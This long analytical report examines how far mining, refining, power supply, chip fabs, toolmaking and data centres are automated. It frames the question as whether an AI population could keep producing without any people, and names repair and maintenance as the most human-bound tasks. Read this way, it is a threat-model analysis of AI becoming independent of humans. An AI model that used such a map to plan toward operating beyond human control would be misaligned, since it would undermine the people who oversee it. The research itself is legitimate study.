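The reply holds only if AI resembles earlier machines, and Bayesian Investor thinks it won't. The blog points out that the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can transfer what it learns from one task to another. It predicts robots that can do general labour about as well as a typical person around 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. It also argues that σ stops mattering to the dispute once the remaining weak links are things like energy rather than human labour. Its case for robots has less support than its case for software, since it relies on two papers on robot dexterity and on extrapolating to physical work the rapid progress that METR and others have measured on computer tasks.

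For the weakest-link argument, the disagreement is about when AI will stop needing people. Even on Bayesian Investor's view, AI needs them until machines can do every essential task. Directed innovation could make that happen much sooner, and it gives some reason to expect that the stage furthest behind today will catch up fastest.

### Growth with people and output without them

These models are designed to estimate how fast output grows while people still work, whereas self-sufficiency depends on whether output stays above zero once the people are gone. Fast growth with people doesn't guarantee any output without them, and slow growth doesn't rule it out.

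In the task model, removing all people means setting L to zero for every task. Output then stays positive only if machines have some productivity at every task and enough of them are in place, or can be in time. This condition is adequacy for the whole chain. Jones and Tonetti use a stricter test, counting a task as automated when machines do it more cheaply than people. If a robot could clear a blocked ore crusher, but at fifty times the cost of a miner, the task would count as human even though the robot could keep the mine running without the miner. Adequacy could therefore be missing from economic data, and Cotra expects outsiders to miss it too.

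An economy can grow fast and still depend on people. In the baseline case of the slower simulation, people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero, but machines never become able to do all of them. Growth would eventually approach 19 per cent a year, yet the economy would produce nothing without people.

The two questions also involve different tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades are comforting a patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. An AI population would need electricians, or robots that could replace them, but it would not need professional athletes. Some human jobs could therefore remain in the wider economy for decades after the AI production chain no longer needs people.

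## How automated mines, refineries and power supply are

Nobody has run a large mine, a refinery or a power grid for long without people. Machines do much of the routine operation in all three, but people do nearly all of the repair. The level of automation varies a lot between sites, and many of the figures come from companies that own or sell the machines.

### Mining

The best-known automated mines are the iron ore mines of the Pilbara, in northern Western Australia. Many of the trucks there have nobody in the cab. A central system assigns each truck a route, and the truck uses satellite positioning and sensors to follow it and stop for obstacles. At the Roy Hill mine, the owner Hancock Iron Ore and the equipment maker Epiroc have converted 78 ordinary trucks to work this way. The companies claim that this fleet has moved more than 500 million tonnes of material, according to The Construction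 Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*. The first 100 million tonnes took over three years, and the latest 100 million took five months.

China has since overtaken Australia. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, of which 3,843 were in China. Two years earlier the Chinese figure was 562, according to Mining Technology. GlobalData's count includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may still carry a driver. *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues) gives a higher count for China. It quotes an official of the national coal association who put the number of driverless vehicles in open-pit coal mines at more than 4,000 in 2025, up from 88 in 2020.

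Much of the Chinese growth is in coal, which matters to AI mainly as fuel for power plants. The largest fleet, 420 trucks, works at the Baishihu coal mine. The Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia put 100 electric trucks into service in May 2025, and its director told China Daily that each one does 20 per cent more work than a truck with a driver, in temperatures as low as −40°C. Copper mines are adopting the trucks too. UA.News' *SANY deploys 60 autonomous electric dump trucks at a mine in Tibet* describes a fleet at about 5,400 metres, where the thin air makes it hard to recruit drivers. Staff can still step in when the system needs help.

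These fleets are a small part of world mining. Robarts (2025), in *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*, reports GlobalData's estimate that 4.2 per cent of the most important mining machines (trucks, surface drills and underground loaders) were autonomous, autonomous-ready or remotely operated, up from less than 1 per cent in 2020. Even in Australia, an early adopter, the share among haul trucks was only "well over 10%".

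#### Remote operation

People still control or supervise some mining machines that have no one in the cab. At the Heidaigou coal mine in Inner Mongolia, 17 trucks drive themselves, but a person fills them. *Robots revolutionizing risky mining operations* (Li, Yuan and Zhu, 2025) describes an operator in a control room moving a 700-tonne shovel with a joystick. Many former truck drivers and drill operators at the Boddington gold mine in Western Australia now supervise autonomous machines from a remote control room, according to the magazine MINE.

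If every human died, the shovel at Heidaigou would stop and the trucks would have nothing to carry. But remote operation brings a mine closer to running without people. When a person can do a job through a screen and a joystick, a sufficiently skilled AI could in principle do it with just the camera feed and the controls, without a robot body. The jobs that nobody can yet do from a control room are therefore a better guide to how much a mine needs people than the number of vehicles with nobody in the cab.

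#### Blasting

One such job is loading the explosives that break hard rock so trucks can carry it. A drill rig, which may be autonomous, first bores a pattern of holes. Workers measure the depth of each hole (dipping) and lower in a detonator with a small booster charge (priming). A special truck then pumps in the main explosive, and the crew seals the top of the hole with gravel (stemming).

Several companies are trying to automate these steps, and most are still testing. *Surface Mining Automation Program* (2026), an announcement by the large explosives supplier Orica, describes plans to start with autonomous dipping and a remotely operated explosives truck. Orica still has to test both at customers' mines, and priming and stemming will come later. Jevons Robotics claims to be further ahead. Robotics Australia Network's *Jevons Robotics Launches ARTEV1000* reports that the company's larger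 vehicle did autonomous stemming and explosives loading during 2024 and 2025. It also reports that crews often go back to handling explosives themselves where the working area is too cramped for vehicles.

ABB's *Automated robot charger pilot solution for remote blasting of rock face* describes a robot that loads explosives into holes in an underground rock face. The robot has to find each hole. It then attaches a detonator and primer to the end of a hose, pushes the hose to the bottom of the hole, and pumps in explosive while pulling the hose out. ABB tested the robot a kilometre down at Garpenberg, a Swedish zinc mine.

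Mining Magazine's *ABB, Boliden and LKAB trial underground blast robot* calls charging (loading explosives into drilled holes) one of the few manual processes left in mining. That may be fair for the cycle of drilling, blasting, loading and hauling, although *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) notes that mines have automated bulldozers less often than trucks. But the claim leaves out the people who keep all these machines working.

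#### Breakdowns and staffing

Driverless mining machines need maintenance as much as ordinary ones do, and their additional sensors and radio networks can also fail. Mechanics replace engines, hoses and worn digger teeth, and repair conveyors and crushers. A large haul truck has tyres about four metres tall, and changing one takes a crew with a special lifting vehicle. When Rio Tinto introduced driverless ore trains in the Pilbara, it wrote over 1,000 documents to qualify staff to operate and maintain them, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*.

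Plans for more advanced mines also rely on human mechanics. AusIMM, the Australasian mining institute, describes a future scenario in which a self-driving vehicle takes a maintenance worker to a bore, and the worker does the repair while the control system keeps other vehicles away for safety.

Driverless trucks have so far not reduced the number of people in Pilbara mining. The Government of Western Australia's *Major commodities* reports that the state's iron ore mines sold a record 905 million tonnes in the year to June 2026. The government's *Economic indicators* reports that they had a record 67,678 full-time-equivalent workers on site that year. This was over 2,000 more than the year before, because companies opened and expanded mines. There were about 75 workers per million tonnes sold. The count seems to include people building new mines, so running the existing ones would take somewhat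 fewer.

The number is high partly because drivers were never most of the workforce. Australia had 1,024 autonomous trucks in July 2025, according to Mining Technology. If each truck once needed five drivers to cover all its shifts, those trucks would have replaced about 5,000 people. Even if all of them had worked in Western Australian iron ore, that would be less than 8 per cent of the people on site there today. MINE reports that Australia's mining skills council expects truck-driving jobs to fall by a double-digit percentage by 2028, but because drivers are a minority of the workforce, this would reduce a mine's total need for people by a smaller percentage.

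#### Quartz and other small mines

Iron ore mining is also unusually easy to automate. The deposits are huge and close to the surface, and a truck can drive the same few roads all day, which helps repay the cost of automation. Robarts says high capital costs, poor connectivity and uncertain returns slowed adoption, particularly at smaller mines. Ten of the nearly 300 mines GlobalData tracks have 30 per cent of the autonomous and remotely operated machines.

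The AI production chain needs small amounts of many materials, some of which come from smaller and more difficult mines. Labour per tonne varies greatly. Chipmakers use gold for some electrical contacts, and Western Australia's gold mines employed 42,819 people on site to produce 212 tonnes, or about 200 people per tonne.

High-purity quartz, most of which comes from Spruce Pine, is the narrowest bottleneck. Manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles made from it, because impurities in an ordinary crucible would spoil the crystal. Two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, mine the quartz there. Hurricane Helene stopped both in September 2024, and they could restart within weeks only because people cleared roads, reconnected power and checked the equipment. Full automation of the mines in the Pilbara would not have helped them restart. Spruce Pine has little effect on automation statistics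 weighted by tonnes or trucks, but a weakest-link estimate has to include it.

### Refining

Software already makes most of the adjustments in a modern chemical plant. The most common controller, PID, compares one measurement, such as temperature, with its target and adjusts a valve to reduce the difference. Advanced process control (APC) predicts how several measurements will change together and adjusts several valves at once. Operators in a control room watch the plant, respond to alarms and take over the tasks these methods handle badly.

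The Japanese control company Yokogawa has given AI control of a distillation tower at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi. The plant makes butadiene for synthetic rubber, using distillation to heat a mixture and separate its components by boiling point. The tower was difficult to automate because operators had to balance conflicting aims. They adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible.

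An ENEOS manager described the handover from operators to AI in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa. Engineers first built a simulator from plant data and trained the AI in it by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from a score. Then, for six months, the AI only recommended settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted. In January 2022 the engineers let the AI control the valves directly. It ran for 35 days without anybody taking over and without producing any substandard butadiene. At the old rate, people would have adjusted the valves more than 3,300 times.

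Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the system after nearly a year of further testing. The companies say it worked while outdoor temperatures varied by 40°C and used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. It also kept working with the same model after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years.

These are company claims, but they are specific and the plant has kept using the system, so they are good evidence that AI can do an operator's routine task reliably for years. However, the AI runs only two valves on one tower. It works within fixed limits, the plant's older alarms and automatic shut-offs remain active, and operators can switch it off at any time. Nobody has tested what would happen in the rest of the plant if the operators left. The tower also still stops for regular maintenance, and opening,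 cleaning and repairing equipment is a very different task from moving a valve.

Makers of chip materials could use similar controls for part of their work. To make polysilicon, they turn crude silicon into a liquid compound and purify it by distillation, much as ENEOS purifies butadiene. They then deposit the silicon onto hot rods inside a closed reactor. This step works in batches, so workers usually have to open the reactor, remove the finished rods and set it up again. An AI that could control the distillation would still need robots to do this manual work.

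#### How many people refining takes

Staffing figures for refineries that serve the chip industry are scarce. Western Australia's alumina industry is a rough comparison, and it is relevant to chips because most gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina. In two data releases, the state reported 6,592 on-site workers in bauxite and alumina and 10.6 million tonnes of alumina in 2025–26, or about 620 workers per million tonnes. That is more than eight times the figure for iron ore.

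The comparison overstates the labour in refining itself, because it also counts bauxite miners and because output was at its lowest in 25 years. Output was low partly because the producer Alcoa had an unstable plant and interrupted gas supplies in early 2026. The rare-earths company Lynas also had problems with the power supply to its Kalgoorlie plant in late 2025. Software can optimise the settings of a refinery that is running normally, but it can do little about an interrupted gas supply.

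#### Concentration in China

Refining is also more concentrated by country than mining. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) puts China's share of world refining of silicon, gallium and rare earths at 80 to 90 per cent. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023, and since late 2024 it has added tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and molybdenum. Van de Graaf also cites International Energy Agency projections that by 2030 data centres could use 75,000 tonnes of silicon a year, about 2 per cent of world demand, and more than a tenth of all gallium.

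The silicon figure can mislead, because much of China's silicon goes into solar panels and metal alloys. Chips need the purest polysilicon, which comes largely from a few firms in Germany, the United States and Japan. Even so, a small number of refineries supply most of what the chip industry uses.

This concentration could make self-sufficiency easier or harder. An AI population would have fewer plants to automate, and Chinese industry is already adopting automation quickly, at least in its mines. But if one of those plants failed, few others could take over, and most of the engineers who know how to fix it work in the same country. New refineries elsewhere, such as the rare-earths plant that Iluka is building at Eneabba in Western Australia, would add spare capacity but would also need staff.

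### Power

Electricity is the stage where automatic control is oldest and most complete. Supply has to match demand from second to second, which is too fast for people to manage by hand. When a tree falls on a high-voltage line, a protective relay detects the fault and cuts off the line within a fraction of a second. Software adjusts the output of power plants every few seconds to keep the grid's frequency steady. In much of the United States, a program recalculates about every five minutes which plants should run and how much power each should produce. If the frequency falls too far, relays automatically disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

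Grid operators do what these systems cannot, such as deciding when a line can go out of service for repair, choosing among emergency measures, and coordinating the restart after a blackout. North American reliability rules require the people who run the high-voltage grid in real time to hold a certificate. On local networks, some utilities let software reroute power around a damaged section automatically, while others require an operator to approve the switching. Van de Graaf expects AI to help balance grids and forecast renewable power, and both uses could start as advice to the operator, as in the first six months at Yokkaichi.

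#### Power plants

The number of people a power plant needs depends mostly on its type. A nuclear plant with one large reactor usually has several hundred permanent staff, while a gas plant of similar output may need only a few dozen. Many solar farms have nobody on site on an ordinary day, because operators monitor them remotely and send a technician when something breaks. Some small gas turbines that run only when demand is high can also start remotely with no staff present.

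Part of the difference is legal. Long-standing US rules require a nuclear plant with one running reactor to have at least four licensed operators on site every shift, including one at the controls at all times. Better software would not change that unless the regulator agreed. Such rules would not bind an AI after every human had died, but until then they keep AI from building a record of running a reactor alone, so neither people nor the AI would have good evidence that it could.

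Repairing a power plant takes many more people than running its control room. When a US nuclear plant shuts down to refuel, every 18 to 24 months, it typically brings in hundreds of temporary workers to inspect, clean and replace equipment. Gas turbines also have to stop periodically so that specialists can open them and replace parts worn by heat. Solar panels have no moving parts, so an AI that wanted to reduce its need for mechanics would have good reason to prefer them. It would still need somebody to replace failed inverters, the electronic units that convert the panels' output for the grid.

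A gas turbine that runs unattended for months still relies on crews who repair the wells, platforms and compressors that supply its fuel. According to Government of Western Australia data, Cyclone Narelle affected several gas projects in March 2026, including Wheatstone and the North West Shelf, and damaged four offshore oil operations. In the same year, a major maintenance shutdown reduced production at the floating gas plant Prelude.

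#### Building and repairing the grid

Robots have begun to do some of the construction. In 2024 the US power company AES launched Maximo, a robot that lifts heavy solar panels and sets them in place. AES claimed that it could halve the time this takes. The work suits a robot because it involves repeating the same movement thousands of times on fairly even ground. Human crews still prepare the site, lay cables and connect the farm to the grid. A robot that can add a new panel to an orderly row may not be able to replace a broken one years later, when the supports have shifted and the wiring is in the way.

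Power lines are harder to automate. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, power companies sent tens of thousands of workers, many from other states, to restore electricity in the south-eastern United States. The workers had to find broken poles along roads that the flood had blocked or washed away, cut up fallen trees, and rebuild the lines, and almost no two jobs were the same. Automatic switches had limited the damage and could restore power to customers whose lines were intact, but not to a town whose only line was on the ground.

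### The most labour-bound tasks

In mining, the task that depends most on people is repairing broken trucks, diggers and conveyors. Charging blast holes, which is part of operating the mine, is a close second, but several companies already have robots for it, at least on trial. None of the projects described here has a machine that can diagnose and repair a broken-down truck. In refining, the task that depends most on people is the maintenance shutdown, when crews open the plant to clean and repair it. In the power stage, it is repairing damaged lines in the field.

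People in all three of these jobs repair the plant, while software and remote control are already taking over work from the operators beside them. This ranking is based on which tasks machines can do today, because the Western Australian job figures do not separate operators from mechanics. Breakdowns also repeat far less often than truck routes or valve settings, so a machine that learns by repetition has less to learn from.

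## How automated chip factories, toolmakers and data centres are

In a modern chip factory, most wafers go from the first step to the last without anybody touching them. Technicians and engineers still repair the machines and work out why chips fail. The firms that build those machines depend more heavily on people, because they make small numbers of very complicated products. A finished data centre needs few staff for its size, but building one takes thousands of people.

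### Chip factories

Wafers travel through the plant in sealed pods of 25. Small vehicles carry the pods along ceiling rails, a system called overhead hoist transport, and lower a pod onto a machine's loading shelf when the machine is free. A robot arm inside the machine takes the wafers out and puts them back after processing, and the pod moves on to the next machine. An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand steps, which can take about three months.

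Software decides where each pod goes next. This is harder than scheduling a car assembly line because every wafer returns to the same kinds of machine dozens of times, so wafers at different stages compete for the same scanner. Some steps also have deadlines. A freshly cleaned wafer, for example, may have to reach the furnace within a few hours, before too much oxide grows on its surface.

Other software controls quality. If a measurement shows that a film came out 2 per cent too thick, the control system shortens the deposition time for the next wafers. It also monitors the sensors in each machine and stops the machine when a reading leaves its normal range, and then somebody usually has to come and inspect it.

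Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* reports that there are hardly any people in the most advanced cleanrooms in Arizona, South Korea, Texas and Taiwan. In some older plants, workers still load wafers into machines by hand. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, plans to bring more than 100 humanoid robots into its older plants over the next few years, and has shown one loading a wafer carrier. But newer plants already have specialised equipment for that job, so the robots' success in older plants would be little evidence that they can do the work that still needs people in the most advanced ones.

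#### Maintenance

Most of that work is maintenance. The plasma that etches circuits into a wafer also erodes the inside of the machine. Technicians regularly shut down the etching chamber, let in air, lift off the lid, remove the worn rings and wipe away deposits. They then fit new parts and seals, tighten the bolts, pump out the air, check for leaks and run test wafers. A badly seated seal can ruin many wafers before anybody finds the cause.

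The trade association SEMI and two Korean industry groups published a white paper on this kind of preventive maintenance in March 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *반도체 업계 "자동화 8년 걸린다…공정 로봇 도입, PM 표준화부터 이뤄져야"*, the white paper found that chipmakers still rely heavily on workers' experience and manual labour. Procedures differ from company to company, and technicians write many records by hand. Most fabs also pack and move spare parts manually.

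The best-known maintenance robot is Dextro, which the toolmaker Lam Research launched in 2024. A technician wheels it up to a machine and guides its arm. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* describes it installing, securing and cleaning parts that wear out. These tasks suit a robot because they are repetitive and need precision, but diagnosing an unfamiliar failure is much harder to turn into a routine.

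Robots have made more progress with inspection. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, uses the four-legged robot Spot in the sub-fab, the floor beneath the cleanroom that holds pumps and other support equipment. According to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026), two of these robots in Singapore completed more than 90,000 inspections between April and November, and 99 per cent of their missions succeeded. They spare people a lot of walking and help catch failures early. But Spot only collects data there, so a person still has to replace a pump that is about to fail. GlobalFoundries plans to start testing the humanoid robot Atlas in early 2027 but has not yet decided which tasks it should do.

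#### Fault-finding and yield

Even when every machine is working, some chips come out defective. Raising the yield, the share of chips that work, is a job for engineers. A small change at step 50 can cause a defect that appears only at step 350, after the wafer has been through hundreds of machines. Yield engineers look for patterns in the failures, guess at a cause, change a setting and run more wafers to see whether they were right.

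AI already does part of the analysis. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026) reports that SK hynix, which makes much of the memory in AI servers, claims to have more than halved the time it spends on tasks such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by using AI. The company describes the software as a decision aid that draws on data about its engineers' past judgements.

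Some fault-finding also requires a visit from the company that made the machine. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) describes a platform through which Samsung shares live process data with about 60 partners, mainly equipment suppliers. Suppliers used to send technicians to diagnose faults, but can now use the platform to do this remotely. A fault that needs only a new setting might then require no visit. A broken part still needs someone at the machine, though that person could follow instructions from an AI.

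#### How many people a fab needs

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, had about 84,000 employees in 2024 and shipped the equivalent of 12.9 million 300-millimetre wafers. That is about 6.5 employees per 1,000 wafers a year. Many of them work in research, sales or administration, so fewer people are needed to keep the plants running. Dong-Ilbo's *스스로 판단하는 ‘AI 팩토리’… 반도체 설계속도 20배 빨라져* (2026) puts the staff of Samsung's chip division at about 70,000, including more than 3,000 in its AI centre.

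A recent pay dispute also suggests how much Samsung needs these people. After its chip workers threatened to strike, the company agreed to a bonus worth 10.5 per cent of its operating profit, provided profits stay above a set level. Saleem expects each memory worker to get about 400,000 dollars this year. Samsung would have had little reason to pay that much if it could run its fabs without its staff. The bonus doesn't show which workers are hard to replace, though, because the union bargained for all of them together.

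#### Plans for autonomous factories

Samsung and SK hynix both have automation plans for 2030, but neither company clearly promises a factory without people. Asia Times relayed South Korean reports that Samsung was planning a fab that "operates without human labor". Samsung (2026) was less specific when it announced its strategy in February, promising to turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, with AI in every stage from incoming materials to final shipment.

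SK hynix defines an autonomous fab as one that learns and makes decisions for itself, so that new designs reach mass production faster, according to ZDNet Korea's *SK하이닉스, 2030년 '자율형 팹' 구축 추진…"AI로 제조 혁신* (2026). A fab could meet this definition and still employ hundreds of mechanics. The purpose is to make more chips. Doh Seung-yong, the company's head of digital transformation, told a conference that existing fabs have to become more productive because new ones take a long time to build, according to The Korea Times (2026).

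SK hynix also intends to automate some physical work. *SK하이닉스, 2030년 '자율형 팹' 구축 선언…'생산·제조 혁신' 추진* (김, 2026) lists parts supply, chemical handling and equipment maintenance as areas for robots. One benefit the company expects is a cut of about 30 per cent in its stock of parts. Holding fewer spare parts would save money but leave the fab with a smaller reserve if deliveries stopped.

Samsung presented its version of the autonomous fab in March, in a video of a mobile robot bringing parts to a faulty machine and a humanoid inspecting it. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids... "Robots Inspect Equipment" [GTC 2026]* (2026) quotes an executive's claim that Samsung's system cuts the time to restore production to about a third. The robots in the video, however, are part of a roadmap. In September, Samsung set up a permanent team to develop fab robots, which will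 likely start with maintenance work now done by contractors and on-site engineers. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the project was in its early stages and that the team was still choosing routes for the robots and collecting data. 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* reported in late November that the chip division has a robotics team under a vice-president, for work that still needs human hands.

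TSMC uses a digital twin (a detailed virtual copy of a plant) called FabTwin to try out layouts for its machines (Buntz, 2026, *SK Telecom puts SK hynix fabs into an NVIDIA Omniverse twin*). Samsung and SK hynix have digital twins too. A twin lets engineers test a change without stopping production, and could be used to train AI, but it doesn't do physical maintenance such as replacing a worn seal.

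The 2030 dates look early if "autonomous" includes maintenance. In a mid-2025 survey included in the March white paper, 79 people at companies such as Intel, Samsung and SK hynix expected automating preventive maintenance to take 8.23 years on average, or until late 2033. According to the white paper, the main obstacle is a lack of common standards. Machines differ in how they open, how much room they leave for a robot and how they record data, so a robot that can service one may be unable to service another. Samsung, SK hynix and their American rival Micron seem to have started on the problem. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, reports that they are working together on charging standards for mobile robots. This is a small step, but such cooperation between competitors suggests that they expect to buy a lot of robots.

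### Toolmakers

Toolmaking shows more clearly than any other stage that a factory can make precise products without being highly automated. An extreme-ultraviolet scanner can position a wafer to within a few atoms' width, but people assemble most of the scanner.

#### Building, installing and servicing a scanner

ASML and its suppliers build the scanner in large modules at several sites. The light source comes from San Diego, other modules from Connecticut, and the laser and optics from Germany. According to dnhkng's *The Silicon Leash*, a blog post on AI's dependence on the chip industry, ASML has more than 5,000 suppliers and a scanner costs 180 to 380 million dollars. Technicians in Veldhoven assemble the modules in a cleanroom, connect thousands of cables and hoses, and test the scanner.

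Machines do the most precise work on Zeiss's mirrors, even though the firm is famous for craftsmanship. If one of the mirrors were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre high, which nobody could achieve by hand. Machines polish the surface, instruments measure the remaining errors, and an ion beam removes them almost atom by atom. People plan the work, handle the mirrors, run the measurements and decide what to correct next.

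A finished scanner weighs about 180 tonnes and is too big to ship whole, so ASML takes it apart, sends it in dozens of containers, and puts it back together in the customer's fab. Assembly and installation together take about seven to nine months. ASML delivered the first scanner of its newest model, which prints finer lines, to Intel in 250 crates, and estimated that installing one takes 250 engineers six months. To save time, ASML has also shipped some scanners before finishing its usual tests and completed the testing at the customer's site, which moves more skilled work into the fab.

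The scanner needs regular service. Molten tin from the light source gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, and technicians have to replace the mirror. ASML keeps thousands of service engineers near its customers for work like this. When its specialists couldn't travel during the COVID-19 pandemic, ASML gave local engineers headsets that let experts in the Netherlands see the machine and guide the repair. An AI could do the experts' part fairly soon, but it would still need an engineer wearing the headset or a robot with comparable dexterity.

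ASML sold 418 lithography machines in 2024, of which 44 were extreme-ultraviolet scanners and the rest were older types. It ended the year with about 44,000 employees, or about 105 per machine sold, though a large share of those employees do research or service machines sold long ago.

#### Is toolmaking the weakest link?

There are three common reasons to think so: toolmakers produce very little, much of the assembly is skilled handwork, and only a few firms can do it.

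Low volume is a good reason to expect slow automation. A robot that fits doors to cars can repeat the task thousands of times a week, which produces plenty of data and pays for the robot. ASML builds less than one extreme-ultraviolet scanner a week and keeps changing the design. But low volume also means that an AI population would need fewer robots. If it had 300 of these scanners and each lasted 20 years, it would have to build 15 a year to replace them. That is about a third of what ASML sold in 2024, and slow robots might be good enough at that rate.

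The handwork matters too, although dexterity is only part of it. Connecting a cable in a scanner takes much the same movements as connecting one anywhere else. Knowing what to do when a module fails its test is harder. Much of that knowledge is unwritten, and ASML's own engineers learn it from few examples.

Having few firms could make automation easier. An AI population would have hundreds of mines to automate but only one maker of these scanners, ASML. However, many of ASML's 5,000 suppliers make special parts in small numbers, such as valves, lenses and sensors, and each supplier has its own methods. Automating ASML's final assembly would leave most of that work to people.

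Toolmaking is therefore a strong candidate for the last stage to be automated. But it is unlikely to be the first stage to fail if people disappeared, because fabs already have scanners, which last for decades. Most of the machines ASML has ever sold are still in use. Without technicians, a fab would have trouble with worn seals and dirty mirrors long before it needed another scanner.

In October 2022, new US export rules led the American toolmakers Lam Research, KLA and Applied Materials to withdraw staff from YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips. YMTC kept producing, which shows that a fab can survive the loss of some outside help. But it still had its own engineers and could turn to Chinese suppliers, so the case doesn't show how long a fab would last with nobody inside.

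dnhkng expects AI to depend on the chip industry for at least another 10 to 20 years, partly because ASML took 17 years and more than 6 billion euros to develop extreme-ultraviolet lithography. That history is a weak basis for a forecast. ASML had to find out whether the technology would work at all, while an AI would start with working scanners that it could take apart and copy. The estimate might still turn out right, since copying thousands of suppliers could also take many years.

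### Would AGI speed up chip production?

One argument for a long dependence is that better engineering would not speed up chip production much. An engineer who builds AI models for a chip factory estimated what would happen if AGI arrived tomorrow and did all computer-based office work at ten times human speed. On this estimate, advanced chip capacity would grow by 16.8 to 18.2 per cent a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14 per cent. After three years, capacity would be at most 65 per cent higher than today, instead of 48 per cent.

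The engineer gives several reasons. ASML can't quickly build more scanners because its suppliers have limits of their own. Yield improves only when a fab runs real wafers and studies the failures, and one run can take months, however fast the analysis is. Simulation can't replace these runs because nobody can model how thousands of steps interact. A fab also takes about 18 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, and better planning might save only three to six months.

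The engineer thinks capable humanoid robots would raise output only a little, perhaps by less than 1 per cent, because advanced fabs are already automated except for maintenance and repair. The robots would first need months of testing, since a robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses. Companies can also train more technicians within a few weeks to two years, which is faster than building millions of robots.

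A good reply is that most of these delays lengthen each job without limiting how many jobs can run at once. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength whether a company pours one foundation or fifty. A wafer takes months to finish, but a fab with spare machines can try many variations in parallel. If AI could do unlimited engineering work and robots could do the manual labour, companies could build far more fabs, supplier plants and scanner factories at once.

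Some of the delay in testing new materials comes from waiting for machines rather than from the chemistry. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Inside SK hynix’s $655 million chip test bed*, an executive at the equipment maker TES says that evaluating a new material typically takes six months to two years, partly because a company must find suitable machines and get time on them. SK hynix is building a test plant with 51 machines to help reduce this delay. The foundation that will run it hopes to bring new technologies to market at least 30 per cent faster, but hasn't explained how it arrived at that figure.

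During the Second World War, US shipyards cut the average time to build a Liberty ship from more than 200 days to about 40 in roughly two years, partly by making large sections in parallel and welding them together. Some of the ships later cracked. Extreme-ultraviolet scanners must be built much more precisely than hulls, so a rush to build them would probably waste a lot of work at first. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from about 65 of these scanners a year to more than 200 within two years.

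The engineer's conclusion seems about right for the next two or three years, because factories and suppliers take that long to expand. The exact percentages are less reliable, and the engineer calls them a guess. The argument is much weaker over ten years, which is long enough to build several rounds of new factories, and weaker still if robots can build them.

Like the economists' growth models, the estimate assumes that people are still at work. If everybody died, the fabs would stop because nobody would do the maintenance that the engineer treats as a small gap in the automation. A robot that raised output by less than 1 per cent today could determine whether a fab could run without people.

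### Data centres

Data centres need fewer people to run than fabs do. In 2024 Meta began building a campus in Louisiana designed for more than 2 gigawatts, where it expected about 500 permanent jobs, or at most one for every four megawatts. This ratio is only a rough guide to how many people are needed to run a data centre, because some of those employees would be guards and office staff, and outside firms service much of the heavy equipment.

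Software does most of the routine operation of a data centre. It assigns work to processors, adjusts the cooling, detects faults and moves jobs away from broken servers. Meta reported that training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 processors needed substantial manual intervention only three times in 54 days. Software can restart a training run without a broken server, but it can't replace the server.

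Data centre technicians replace processors, power supplies and cables, clean the ends of optical fibres, and check the coolant pipes for leaks. Electricians and mechanics maintain the transformers, batteries, pumps, chillers and backup generators. Most of these jobs are easier for a robot than repairing a power line in a storm, because the floor is flat, the lighting is good and thousands of racks are identical. The tangle of cables and hoses behind each rack is the difficult part for a robot.

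#### Running a site without staff

The clearest test of a data centre with nobody inside was Microsoft's Project Natick. In 2018 the company sealed 864 servers in a nitrogen-filled steel cylinder and sank it off Scotland's Orkney Islands for two years. The servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar ones on land. So a data centre does not need people from day to day, and keeping people and oxygen away from the hardware may even help. However, the cylinder used only about as much power as two modern AI racks, it took its electricity from the shore, and servers that failed stayed broken. Microsoft has since ended the project.

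Robots could extend that time by making repairs. In 2024, Microsoft researchers described prototypes that handle optical transceivers, the small plug-in parts that connect cables to network equipment. Transceivers are a sensible place to start because they fail often and are easy to remove. The data-centre company Novva uses Spot robots to patrol its site in Utah, where they check temperatures and look for intruders. Like the robots in GlobalFoundries' sub-fab, they can report a problem but not fix it.

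#### Building and refilling a site

Building a data centre takes far more people than running one. Meta expected up to 5,000 construction workers at its Louisiana site, ten times the permanent staff. Construction workers prepare the ground, put up steel, lay pipes and install the electrical equipment, and the layout changes as the building goes up. A robot that swaps parts in a finished hall could do little of this work.

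An AI population that only wanted to keep its existing data centres could avoid most construction, but it would still have to replace the hardware inside. If a 2-gigawatt campus held 15,000 racks and each lasted six years, about seven racks would need replacing every day. A rack of 72 processors weighs about 1.4 tonnes, and someone has to connect it to power, coolant and the network.

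## Work that every stage shares, and where the chain ends

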